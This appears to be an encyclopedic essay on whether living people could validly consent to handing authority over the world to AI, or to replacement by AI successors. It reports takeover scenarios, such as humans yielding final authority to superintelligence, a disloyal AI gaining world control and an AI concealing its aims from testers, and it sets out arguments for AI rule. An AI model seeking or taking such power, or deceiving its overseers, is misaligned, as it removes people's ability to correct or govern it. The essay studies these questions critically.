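# Consent of living people to a voluntary handover of the world to AI successors

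## What a handover to AI would be, and what consent does

A handover to AI is a transfer of final authority over humanity's collective future from humans to artificial intelligence systems. Some writers call it a "handoff" instead. Writers usually have in mind a transfer to a superintelligence, a system that far surpasses human intelligence, and some of the people who build or study AI think humans should make the transfer willingly. Since autumn 2026, the view that humans should survive but entrust their future to AI has been called handoverism, more often by its critics than by its supporters. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes moving to San Francisco and finding that many people there count rule by a benevolent AI among the better outcomes still available. Teslo finds it hard to see where the consent of most of humanity would come in. The requirements for getting that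 consent from people now alive depend first on exactly what they would be consenting to.

### Delegation, handover and replacement

People already let AI make decisions for them. This is delegation as long as they can review those decisions and take them back. The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, gives the example of a hospital that lets an AI system decide much of its patients' care because the evidence shows it is more competent than the doctors and nurses. A hostile system could easily kill patients, but a hospital that keeps its doctors can return to them next week. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish routine delegation from the danger they call permanent disempowerment, which begins when people lose for good the means of changing the objectives, the rules and who holds authority.

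In a handover, humans live on, possibly in comfort, without those means. The plainest example would be a constitution that gives an AI system the last word on all law and contains no procedure for taking it back. Kokotajlo offers a subtler example from *AI 2027*, a fictional account of a race to superintelligence. By July 2028 in the story, a human Oversight Committee still has formal authority over an American superintelligence, but the AI makes nearly all the decisions that matter. When it negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, the committee raises no objection, because every earlier objection ended with the AI patiently explaining why the members were wrong.

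*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Delegation gives AI some of the work of achieving human goals, and a handover also lets it set the goals, at least for the largest questions. A handover might not be permanent. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a short essay from August 2026, says that AIs could well hand decisions back, and advises against dismantling human institutions in the meantime. But if that return depends on the AI's willingness, the arrangement is still a handover, because humans can end a delegation whether or not the AI agrees.

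In a replacement, humans also cease to exist or dwindle away after the handover, and AI remains as their successor. Successionism is the view that this would be acceptable, or good, if the successor is worthy. Teslo cites an essay in which Ginevra Lily Davis calls humans an intermediary step and compares them to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Replacement could happen without violence. A last generation might live out its years in comfort and have no children, while AI systems spread to other stars. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the loss of reproductive viability from extinction, which comes only when the last human is gone.

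A patient in the AI-run hospital gives up a human's judgment on her treatment, but she can ask for it back. In a handover, people would give up political self-rule, the right to choose and remove those who govern. Elections might continue, but the winners would not have final authority.

A handover would also affect property and livelihoods, because whoever holds final authority over a society can rewrite its rules on ownership, tax and work. Teslo reports that people in the AI industry treat the permanent displacement of human labour almost as a given. If they are right, most people would have to live on something other than wages. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes one possible arrangement, which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2024. Under it, AI systems might distribute resources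 according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on principles that derive from human values. People in such an economy could be far richer than they are today, yet the system might be able to reassign anything they owned.

Replacement would require people to give up even more than that, either their lives if it happened quickly or having descendants if it happened slowly. Someone who would gladly trade a vote for abundance might refuse to give up either.

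### How consent works

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) quotes the legal scholar Heidi Hurd, who wrote that consent turns "a theft into a gift" and a trespass into a dinner party. The physical actions are the same in each pair. If a man walks out of a house with a painting, whether he has done wrong depends on whether the owner agreed.

If a patient has a right not to be cut, everyone else, including surgeons, has a duty not to cut her. By consenting, she lifts that duty for one surgeon and one operation. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes consent as releasing people from duties, and Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, similarly describes the standard framework, in which consent gives permission or waives a right. According to the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent*, American courts first recognized that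 treatment needs the patient's consent in a 1914 case, *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*, and the doctor's duty to supply the relevant information dates only from 1957.

Consent waives only the consenter's own rights, so a patient cannot consent to an operation on the man in the next bed. Consent also covers an act only under a certain description, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* puts it. Someone who agrees to let AI run the hospitals has not thereby agreed to let it run the country, and someone who agrees to let it run the country has not thereby agreed to be part of the last human generation.

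A waiver also has to be valid. The standard conditions are that the person giving it is competent, informed, and free, and expresses consent through some act. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh 2022) lists nine criteria, including that the consenter is paying attention and that the party asking is honest, but most of them make one of these four conditions more precise.

Competence is the capacity to understand a choice and make it. Young children and unconscious patients lack it, so in medicine a proxy decides for them, or doctors follow instructions the patient wrote earlier. A handover would affect every child alive, so somebody would have to waive the children's rights for them.

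*Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, an article on what a consenter must grasp, holds that a competent volunteer who does not understand what she is authorising has not validly consented. Lying to her about anything pertinent also invalidates her consent. Nobody can know everything, and courts have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant given her own values. For a handover, these standards could require very different disclosures. AI engineers might have a customary list of risks that leaves out something a priest or a farmer would want to know.

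Consent is not free if it is coerced. On the usual philosophical definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a person is coerced when someone threatens her with a serious loss, measured against what she has or ought to have, if she refuses. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, argues that a penalty on refusal makes the resulting consent invalid by default, though other considerations can override this. Desperate circumstances need not invalidate consent. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors amputated the legs of people who would otherwise have died, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as obvious that they could rightly do so with the patients' consent. On one account it reports, consent fails when the offer itself unfairly narrows a person's options, as a robber's does but a surgeon's does not.

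A common argument for a handover appeals to an emergency. Kokotajlo imagines an arms race on the brink of world war, in which putting AIs in charge looks like the best option left. People could validly agree to that, as the patients in Haiti agreed to amputation. Their consent would not be invalid just because the party asking for authority had helped to cause the emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the amputations permissible even if past American meddling had contributed to the injuries. But a threat such as "agree, or we will release the system anyway" would invalidate consent, because it is much closer to the robber's demand than to the surgeon's offer.

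The last condition for consent is an outward act, such as signing a form, voting, or holding out an arm for an injection. Philosophers disagree about whether a private state of mind could be enough in principle, but medicine seems to require some behaviour, and strangers can hardly rely on an answer that nobody has given. Silence is the difficult case. A patient who does not protest as a nurse approaches with a syringe has consented tacitly, because both know that silence is conventionally taken as consent in that situation.

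### What falls short of consent

Wanting something is different from authorising it. The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* describes how the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress separate deciding in favour of a plan from authorising it. A woman who tells a pollster that AI would run the economy better has stated a preference but authorised nobody. A patient who dreads an operation but signs the consent form has authorised it without wanting it. Resignation can be mistaken for either preference or authorisation. One AI developer told Teslo that the permanent disempowerment of humanity was not his preferred outcome but that he could see no other option. He was making a forecast, and a whole population could share it without anyone having consented to that outcome.

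Benefit is easier to mistake for consent, since the case for a handover usually rests on it. Plato argued that those who want to be governed should go to whoever is able to govern, as the sick go to a physician. According to Mills, supporters of giving AI more authority now reason similarly from self-driving cars: once statistics show the cars to be safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less, if at all. Medicine has largely rejected the idea that a doctor's expertise gives him authority over the patient. When a competent Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, doctors may not force one on him, even to save his life. In politics, the philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that superior knowledge automatically confers legitimate authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies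 his point to superintelligent government.

The two analogies differ, however, because the man who refuses blood risks his own life, while a bad driver risks other people's. The medical rule makes an exception when refusal would severely endanger third parties. So an advocate of handover who could show that human rule endangers everyone would have a stronger case than one who could show only that AI rule would be nicer.

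Hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under stated ideal conditions whether or not they actually give it, comes closest to actual consent. When a patient arrives unconscious and needs blood, doctors transfuse her because she would surely have agreed. Perhaps fully rational people would likewise agree to be ruled by a benevolent superintelligence. Enoch sets out two objections. First, consent is a power, and a power has its effect only when someone exercises it, just as a runner who would have won under other conditions does not get the medal. Second, the imagined agreement seems to add no justification. If the patient would have agreed because she wants to live and cares about people and projects, those facts already justify the transfusion. Likewise, if rational people would accept AI rule because it would be good, its goodness already provides the whole justification.

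Enoch thinks hypothetical consent survives these objections in part. People care about autonomy for at least two reasons: they want their lives to fit their own deep commitments, which Enoch calls nonalienation, and they want the final say, which Enoch calls sovereignty. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but cannot stand in for sovereignty. Enoch's examples concern patients, unsafe bridges and states, not AI, but a handover transfers the final say, so this limit applies directly to it. Most living adults can also be asked for their actual consent, unlike an unconscious patient.

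### One outcome for everyone

Consent to surgery is a simple case because each patient decides only about their own body. If one patient refuses, other patients can still have their operations. But a handover of the whole world would also take authority from the people who refused, unless some territory could stay outside it. If a single refusal were enough to stop the handover, the person who refused would be deciding for everyone else.

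If all but one person in a million agreed, a world of eight billion people would still contain 8,000 who did not. Other people's waivers would not lift the duties owed to these 8,000, since a person can waive only duties owed to themselves. Binding the 8,000 to the decision would require a further principle, such as the fairness of a vote, and that principle would need its own defence.

Politics relies on such principles all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that changes to traffic rules greatly affect accident rates, yet nobody thinks they need each citizen's consent. Attempts to show that government rests on individual consent have not gone well. John Locke required each person's consent to the laws but counted merely living under them as consent. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected, as Singh recounts, that the law then treats people who never consented exactly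 like people who did. Voters can at least repeal a traffic rule, though. In medicine, the need for robust consent grows with an intervention's risk, its impact, and how far it depends on contested values, and by those measures a handover is more like major surgery than a change to a speed limit.

It is also unclear who would be giving the consent. A company, a government or a coalition of governments might hand its own decisions to AI. In another episode of *AI 2027*, a fictional company lets its AI, Agent-4, design a more capable successor. Kokotajlo points out that if Agent-4 is disloyal, the whole world could plausibly end up under its control. The company may be entitled to organise its research as it likes, but here it puts other people's rights at risk without asking them.

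Those rights also differ in kind. Each person holds the right to life individually, and few people would let a majority waive it for a minority. People exercise self-rule together, so it is more plausible that they could give it up together, by a vote. That also makes it harder to say how much one person's refusal should count.

There are four main views about consent to a handover. Some people think consent is unnecessary if AI would decide better. This position draws support from an essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, arguing that philosophically reflective AIs would be less likely than humans to make horrendous moral errors. Others think a fair vote is enough and binds the people who lose it. A third group would require every person to agree, which gives each a veto. A fourth group thinks no consent, even if unanimous, could authorise a permanent handover,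 because people cannot give away their right to self-rule, just as they cannot give away their right to be free from slavery.

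## The view that better decisions by AI make consent unnecessary

People who hold this view judge a government by its decisions. They think that if AI would decide far better than humans, humans should let it, and that getting everyone's permission first is at most desirable. The fullest recent defence is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026). Bentham's Bulldog would transfer power only after AIs had passed several tests of motive and ability, and hopes this would happen through ordinary legal change. But the case for the transfer rests on how good the results would be, and human agreement matters mainly as one way to achieve them.

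### Virtue, intellect and speed

Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to surpass people in virtue, intellect and speed. Evolution shaped human motives with no regard for morality, but engineers can build AIs with moral aims in mind, so there is no obvious limit on how honest or compassionate an AI could become. A society would need intellect for problems such as dividing up the resources of space without wasting them in competition. It would need speed because, once AI accelerates technology, some dangers may develop faster than any human can think. Bentham's Bulldog already suspects that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would make better decisions than most presidents if it were coherent enough to hold the office.

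Much of the essay concerns moral error. Past societies persecuted people over race, sex and religion, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid terrible mistakes. One possible mistake is neglecting the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about. If conscious digital minds are possible, they could vastly outnumber humans, and humans might mistreat them on a huge scale. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future following a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one following the right values, and that a future nobody steers would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On those guesses, a future that humans leave unsteered would achieve less than 1% of what was possible.

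Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping humans in charge with AI as their adviser, because people would take the advice they already half agreed with and ignore the rest. The errors that remained would be the ones people were most opposed to correcting. This is a reasonable point about advice, but it makes consent harder to get. If it is right, much of the good of a handover would come from AI making decisions that people would have refused to make, and an honest request for their consent would have to tell them so.

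Bentham's Bulldog suggests that democratic participation may be valuable only for its results. Voters already leave most decisions to representatives, and children cannot vote at all. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop. On this view, giving humans a veto over a superintelligence would be like giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, from which Bentham's Bulldog infers that AI rule would benefit at least billions of beings for each human who lost a say. Similarly, taking away one person's vote would be worth it if that prevented a war that would wipe out a continent.

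These comparisons are weaker than they look. Voters can dismiss their representatives, children grow up and get the vote, and patients can refuse the cancer drugs that scientists choose to develop. Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, whereas citizens disagree about what their society should aim for. Bentham's Bulldog replies to this last point that AIs with enough philosophical skill could find out what is worth aiming for, or work out a fair compromise if there is no fact of the matter. But trusting them to do that is very different from trusting Carlsen, because anyone can see who won a chess game, while it is much harder to tell whether an AI has found the right aims or a fair compromise.

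The most interesting proposal in the essay is to hand over power by giving digital minds the vote. They could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions, and the change would follow liberal principles. This has serious historical precedent. Countries that gave women the vote did not need the permission of each man whose share of power would shrink, and abolishing slavery did not require the consent of slaveholders. People have no right to a share of power that depends on wrongly shutting others out. If digital minds have the same moral standing as humans, human consent to giving them the vote may be irrelevant.

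But women already existed when they demanded the vote, whereas someone would have to decide to create billions of digital voters. One reader, commenting on Forethought's website, argued that powerful people would mass-produce digital minds that voted in their interests. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs controlled by a corporation or state would presumably not be virtuous, so this would not be the handover the essay recommends. The reader answered that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait until they had the vote, and then rewrite them. The reader seems right, because an AI's good character at the time of the transfer doesn't prevent someone from retraining it afterward.

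### Making way for a successor

Successionists apply similar reasoning to replacing humans with AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In a later book, *Robot*, he wrote that people should give these machines every advantage and bow out when humans could no longer contribute.

Moravec mostly offered a vision, but the philosopher Derek Shiller made an explicit argument in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build conscious minds with whatever traits they like, and without human cruelty, ageing or disease. He starts from a principle most people accept, that it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, as with pollution that heats the planet. The principle holds even though such choices also change which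 people are later born. Shiller sees no good way to accept it while rejecting its counterpart, that we should greatly benefit future generations when we would lose comparatively little by doing so. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial beings might use them to live much better lives than humans do. Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave its resources to them.

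Shiller argues that building successors from scratch would probably be easier than improving humans, because nobody designed human bodies and minds to be repaired. Even perfected humans, he adds, would need a lot of food and space. For people who value humanity for the variety it adds to the world, he suggests letting small human communities survive.

Shiller does not think any of this would justify forcing the change on living people. He imagines a gradual decline in the human population, and he allows that people may have a right to choose what kind of children to have. His thesis is therefore about what humanity ought to choose. A rich man may have a strong duty to give to charity, but that does not entitle his neighbours to take his money and donate it for him. Even if Shiller's argument is sound, it does not remove the need for permission.

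Shiller's argument may even give an extra reason to ask living people for their consent, because it works only if extinction would harm them comparatively little. Shiller imagines the last humans living in comfort, with their artificial descendants for company. Someone who has always hoped for grandchildren could still find this a terrible loss, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure such losses without consulting the people who would bear them.

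TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* covers the ideas of Dan Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj. Faggella hopes for a "worthy successor", which roughly means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it govern in humanity's place. Bentham's Bulldog borrows the phrase and prefers a worthy successor to what Faggella calls an "eternal hominid kingdom". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a guest on Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, instead pictured the worthy successor as a wiser civilisation, with AI among the tools that help people think more clearly. If Carlsmith's version is achievable, much of the gain in wisdom might come without anyone giving up authority.

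### Authority as a service

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander defended handover in *Against Against Handover*, which describes five versions of it. As Teslo reads the essay, Alexander favours the one he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning it had the values they intended, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity than direct it himself, and he suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

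This view is easiest to accept if the state is a kind of service provider. Few people want a say in how a water company runs its pumps as long as the water is clean, and they would gladly switch to a better company. But the customers can complain to a regulator, and the company does not decide whether their town goes to war. Alexander's condition that people must satisfy themselves about the AI also has a gap, because the engineers who tested it could be satisfied long before most of humanity was.

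The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a much more careful version of this idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which he called the service conception of authority. According to Raz, one party normally has legitimate authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following that party's directives than by trying to work out those reasons herself. For example, a hiker has a good reason to avoid avalanches, and she will avoid them more reliably by turning back when her mountain guide tells her to than by judging the snow herself. The guide's order then replaces her own judgement about the snow, rather than being one more consideration for her to weigh.

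Consent plays only a secondary part in Raz's account, which makes the account useful to advocates of handover. A superintelligence might meet his test on almost every subject. An objector would not help her case by saying that she does not care about wild animals, because the reasons that apply to her include moral reasons she has failed to notice.

Raz's account also limits authority. On his view, authority can vary by person and subject. A government may have authority over most people on drug safety, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than its officials. This limit would matter less under a superintelligence, because there might be no subject on which any human knew more than it did. A more important limit is that Raz held that his test justifies authority only where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself. Even if a matchmaking program chose happier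 marriages than people choose for themselves, people could still be right to insist on choosing.

Whether better decisions make consent unnecessary depends largely on whether collective self-rule is more like avalanche safety, where people defer to experts, or marriage, where they want to choose for themselves. The comparison with avalanche safety gains some support from how little a single voter decides in a large country. A commenter in the discussion at Forethought argued that as a population grows, each person's influence approaches zero, and democracy's remaining advantage over dictatorship is mostly the quality of its government. Another commenter thought people could have more control over their own lives under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius" than they have today. That may be true, but voters can remove a government together even though hardly any of them could do it alone, and a handover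 would take away that shared power. Many people who would happily let an AI manage a river might also refuse to let it decide whether humanity should have another generation.

On Raz's account, authority also lasts only as long as people do better by following it. If the guide gets drunk, the hiker should go back to using her own judgement. In a handover, people would have no way to stop obeying the AI if its judgement got worse or its values changed. Bentham's Bulldog recognises this risk and would ideally make an early handover reversible through some legal process like a constitutional convention. If humans could use that process without the AI's agreement, the arrangement would be delegation, which fits Raz's account much better.

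Stephen Darwall has objected that Raz's test shows only that obeying would be wise, not that anyone has a right to rule. A hiker who ignores a good guide is foolish, but she does not wrong the guide. David Estlund similarly objects to treating experts as bosses. If they are right, an AI's superior judgement is an excellent reason to listen to it, but an advocate of handover still has to explain why the AI may give orders.

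### What people would agree to if they knew better

Another argument for not asking people appeals to hypothetical consent. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of someone about to drink a liquid that she would refuse if she knew it was poisoned. She already has a reason not to drink it. Similarly, if people would want what a wise AI wants after enough reflection, they have a reason to want it now.

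The best-known objection to relying on imagined agreement comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He was responding to John Rawls, who had argued for principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is not a weaker form of an actual contract, because "it is no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday I would sell you my painting for $100 because I do not know it is valuable. On Tuesday I learn what it is worth. A court cannot make me sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday because I would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin accepted that imagining an agreement can help to show that its terms are fair, but in that case the justification comes entirely from their fairness, as in Enoch's second objection.

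An advocate of handover could reply that Dworkin's seller would have agreed out of ignorance, while people would agree to a handover out of knowledge. But even when an owner would sell if she understood the art market better, the buyer may not take the painting and leave a fair price on the table. He can instead give her a good argument for selling. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at presenting arguments to people, so if the case for a handover is sound, real agreement might not be hard to get.

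Bentham's Bulldog doubts this because people often understand a moral argument and do nothing about it. Most people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, for example, go on eating it. But this makes it less plausible that the imagined agreement belongs to the people it is supposed to bind. The woman with the poisoned drink wants to stay alive, and learning about the poison only changes how she goes about it. A critique that a reader had an AI write and posted at Forethought points out that moral reflection might instead change what a person ultimately wants. The woman is plainly still herself after she learns about the poison, but if someone would approve a handover only after acquiring new ultimate aims, it is much less clear that the changed person can speak for the original one.

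### Permission and partiality

A surgeon who is right about the best treatment still needs the patient's permission. But advocates of handover can appeal to medicine's exception for refusals that endanger other people, and can count minds that do not yet exist among those at risk. Quarantine might then be a closer comparison, since health officials may confine someone with a dangerous infection without their consent to protect others.

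Quarantine is probably the best comparison available to defenders of this view, but it supports less than they want. Officials may confine a man only while he is infectious, and only as far as protecting others requires. In a well-run country, he can also challenge his confinement in court. By the same standard, the danger of humans torturing digital minds might justify taking that power away from humans, and perhaps control of the deadliest weapons too, but it would not justify permanently taking final authority over everything else.

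Other critics do not accept that people must be impartial between humans and their possible successors. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, compares humanity to a family and argues that humans are right to put people first, just as parents are right to put their children first. Shiller would call this a bias. He argues that attachment to our own species resembles attachment to our own sex or race, and that a fair judge would set it aside.

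Ordinary morality lies somewhere between them. A mother may leave her house to her idle son rather than to a more deserving stranger, but she may not steal the stranger's food for her son. If that is the right model, humans may decline to give up their place to beings whose lives would go better, but they may not abuse such beings once they exist. Shiller could insist that racial loyalty also feels natural to those who have it. The difference may be that a racist excludes people who already have an equal claim to a share of the world, whereas minds that nobody has created do not yet have such a claim.

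Zhou also denies that any AI could be the impartial judge this view requires. He sees every mind, human or artificial, as a coalition of competing wills, and thinks a permanent settlement among them would create permanent losers who would be right to resist it. He states for the record that he does not consent. If only the quality of decisions matters, his statement is at most information about his preferences, which the AI would weigh along with everything else. But if people have a right to rule themselves, he has refused, and anyone who wants to override his refusal has to justify doing so.

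### Children as heirs

Every generation eventually hands the world to the next without a vote, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks a gradual handover to AI could resemble this. People expect their descendants to disagree with them about morality, yet most would still oppose locking in today's values, just as we are glad the ancient Egyptians did not lock in theirs. If human values will drift anyway, it seems better for careful moral reflection to guide the drift than for chance or competition to do so.

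The comparison shows that people can accept a future they do not control. But power passes to children slowly, mostly as their elders retire and die. An old woman keeps her vote when her grandchildren get theirs, and each grandchild gets only one. A handover to AI could take final authority from people in the middle of their lives, so it needs a justification that ordinary inheritance does not.

Upbringing also differs from AI training because children learn their values in hundreds of millions of households, from parents who disagree with one another and cannot rewrite a child's mind, whereas a few companies build the leading AIs and can retrain them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests two ways to reduce this concentration of power. An international project, with many parties represented, could build the AIs that would govern, or governments could require that leading AIs from different companies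 all agree on a plan before any handover of power. Either would make the process fairer. But an international project would also need people to agree on who represents them and what values the AIs should have, so much of the problem of consent would return at an earlier stage.

People can also want artificial heirs without wanting them to rule. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that creating them could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This reason for creating them does not require letting them rule, just as a couple can find great meaning in having a child without putting the child in charge of the household.

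The comparison with children often rests on a belief that AI will eventually take over whatever anyone prefers, which would make asking permission look pointless. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this likely in the very long run. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, says many people in the AI industry share this belief, which he calls a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that these people think the outcome is inevitable but not necessarily good. Ball rejects the belief, pointing out that its adherents would probably have expected AI this capable to have caused far more unemployment by now. He also admits that he could be wrong, and that if fully autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones, many basic tenets of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

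Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, is more pessimistic than Ball about the alternatives to a handover. He thinks most of the plans he has seen for keeping humans in charge of superintelligent AI are worse than a handover or too unstable to last. The one exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. As long as that option remains open, a handover would be a choice, and the people who would live under it could still be asked for their consent.

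## The view that a fair vote can bind everyone

If asked whether to hand final authority to AI, the world's people would disagree with one another. People who think a fair vote is enough believe the result would bind those who voted against it, much as an election binds people whose party lost. But since nobody can waive another person's rights, they need to explain why losing a vote creates a duty to accept the result. In *Five to Four* (2014), an article about voting among judges, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron lists the usual defences of majority decision: it is efficient, it tends to find the best answer, and it respects people as political equals. All three lend some support to a vote on a handover, though their defenders mostly had in mind communities that would go on voting afterwards.

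### Why the losers should accept the result

The classic argument comes from Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*. Locke starts with people who live under no government and says that each of them must personally agree to join a community. Once they have joined, the community is one body, and a body can only move one way at a time, so it has to go "whither the greater force carries it", which means where the majority wants. If members could ignore any decision they disliked, joining would have changed nothing. If every decision needed everyone's agreement, the community would decide almost nothing, because some members would be ill or busy and others would disagree. Locke adds that the members may expressly agree to require more than a bare majority.

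The appeal to force is odd because a well-armed minority may be stronger than the majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives a better reading, in which each member's interests and rights have equal worth, so the side with more members should prevail.

Locke's argument doesn't extend easily to a worldwide vote. He thinks a majority's power comes from an earlier agreement that every member made, and humanity has never made one. He says that each political community is still in a state of nature with respect to the rest of mankind. So under his argument, a majority of Canadians might be able to bind Canada, but a majority of humanity could not. He also denies that a legislature can transfer its lawmaking power, because the people authorised it "only to make laws, and not to make legislators". The ordinary legal change that Bentham's Bulldog hopes for would therefore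 not be enough if it meant an act of Congress or Parliament, since at a minimum the people themselves would have to decide.

Waldron's own defence of majority voting in politics depends much less on an original agreement. People who share a society disagree even about rights and justice, yet they need common decisions. *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber, 2012) quotes Waldron as saying that majority decision gives "equal weight to each person's view" in choosing the view of the group. The philosopher Thomas Christiano adds that people need to be able to see that others are treating them as equals. Everyone has a biased and fallible understanding of other people's interests, so people have little reason to trust a ruler's private assurance that he has weighed their interests fairly, whereas anyone can check that votes are equal. On Christiano's view, a citizen who defies a democratic decision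 because she thinks it unjust is claiming a greater right than her neighbours to shape the life they share.

This seems to me<br>

the best reason for letting a vote settle the matter. If a small group could stop a handover that billions of people wanted, its members' views would count for more than everyone else's. The same reasoning condemns a company that starts a handover without asking anyone.

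Christiano also argues that because a democracy's authority comes from equality, it loses that authority when it publicly treats some members as inferiors, for example by taking away their votes. A handover would take final authority from everyone at once, which would leave humans equal to one another. But they would still be biased and fallible, and without the procedure that let each of them see that they counted equally, they would have to take the AI's word that they did.

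### May's theorem

Eisgruber asks how anyone gets from equal respect to majority voting in particular. Tossing a coin treats people equally too. The mathematician Kenneth May supplied part of the answer in 1952. His theorem, as *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* explains, shows that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

- It gives a result, which may be a tie, however people vote.
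- It ignores who cast which vote (anonymity).
- It favours neither option, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too (neutrality).
- It responds to changes of mind, so if the vote is tied and one person moves towards an option, that option wins.

A coin toss fails the last condition, and a dictatorship fails anonymity. A supermajority rule, which sets the threshold above half the votes, fails neutrality, although it still treats voters identically, as Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out. Suppose a handover needs two thirds of the vote and 60 of 100 people support it. Human rule would continue, as it would if everyone switched sides.

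May's theorem supports a simple majority only if the rule ought to be neutral between the options. A good reason to favor refusal here is that people could reverse it next year, but could not reverse a handover. Advocates of a handover could reply that refusing may be just as final, if delay leads to a world war or lets a worse AI take control. In that case the rule should not favor either option. How much support to require therefore depends partly on whether refusing would keep the choice open.

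The theorem also covers only two options, and a handover has at least two alternatives: delegation and a ban on building superintelligence. Voters could split into three equal groups. The first prefers a handover, then delegation, then a ban. The second prefers delegation, then a ban, then a handover. The third, whose view is closer to Mowshowitz's, wants a ban but would rather have a handover than leave humans in charge of a superintelligence. Two thirds of these voters would prefer a handover to delegation, two thirds delegation to a ban, and two thirds a ban to a handover.

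Whoever sets the order of voting can then pick the winner. If people first choose between delegation and a ban, delegation wins, and then loses to a handover in the second round. If they first choose between a handover and delegation, the handover wins, and then loses to the ban. In ordinary politics, supporters of a discarded option can bring it back later, but they could not do so after a handover, so whoever set the order of voting might have decided the future of the world.

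### Whether a large majority is likely to be right

A vote might also deserve obedience because its result is likely to be correct. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a result now called the jury theorem. It assumes that one of two options is correct, that each voter is more likely than not to pick it, and that voters' errors are independent of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

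Suppose each voter has a 51% chance of being right. A majority of 101 such voters will be right about 58% of the time, a majority of 1,001 about 74%, and a majority of 10,001 almost 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97% for 10,000 voters, which is too high. With billions of voters, a mistake would be practically impossible.

Real electorates are much less reliable because their errors are not independent. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but they may still all rely on the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a version of the theorem that allows for shared evidence. In that version, as the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way.

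For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that the public evidence about an AI is sound, in which case each voter has a 60% chance of judging the AI correctly. If the evidence is misleading, each voter's chance falls to 40%. On average, a voter is right 56% of the time, so Condorcet's original theorem would imply that a majority of billions is almost certain to be right. But the majority would be wrong whenever the evidence was misleading, which is 20% of the time, and adding more voters would not help. People all over the world would judge a proposed AI ruler largely from the same test results and the same companies' reports, so an AI that had hidden its aims from its testers would have misled nearly everyone at once.

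The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, as the question of whether an AI is honest does. The question of whether people should go on governing themselves, even if they do it worse than AIs would, may not have one.

### When there is no later vote

People who lose an election have a practical reason to accept the result, since they may win the next one. The same possibility gives the winners a reason to treat the losers decently. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae made a related argument that someone who doesn't know which side she will be on should want majority rule, because over many votes it will give her what she wants most often. In a committee of three, where each member is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, a member gets her way 75% of the time under majority rule, but only 62.5% of the time if a single objection can block a proposal.

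Rae's argument assumes that the voter has no special attachment to the status quo. It also adds up the votes she wins, which makes sense only if the votes matter about equally. Winning a hundred votes on taxes does not make up for losing the vote on a handover.

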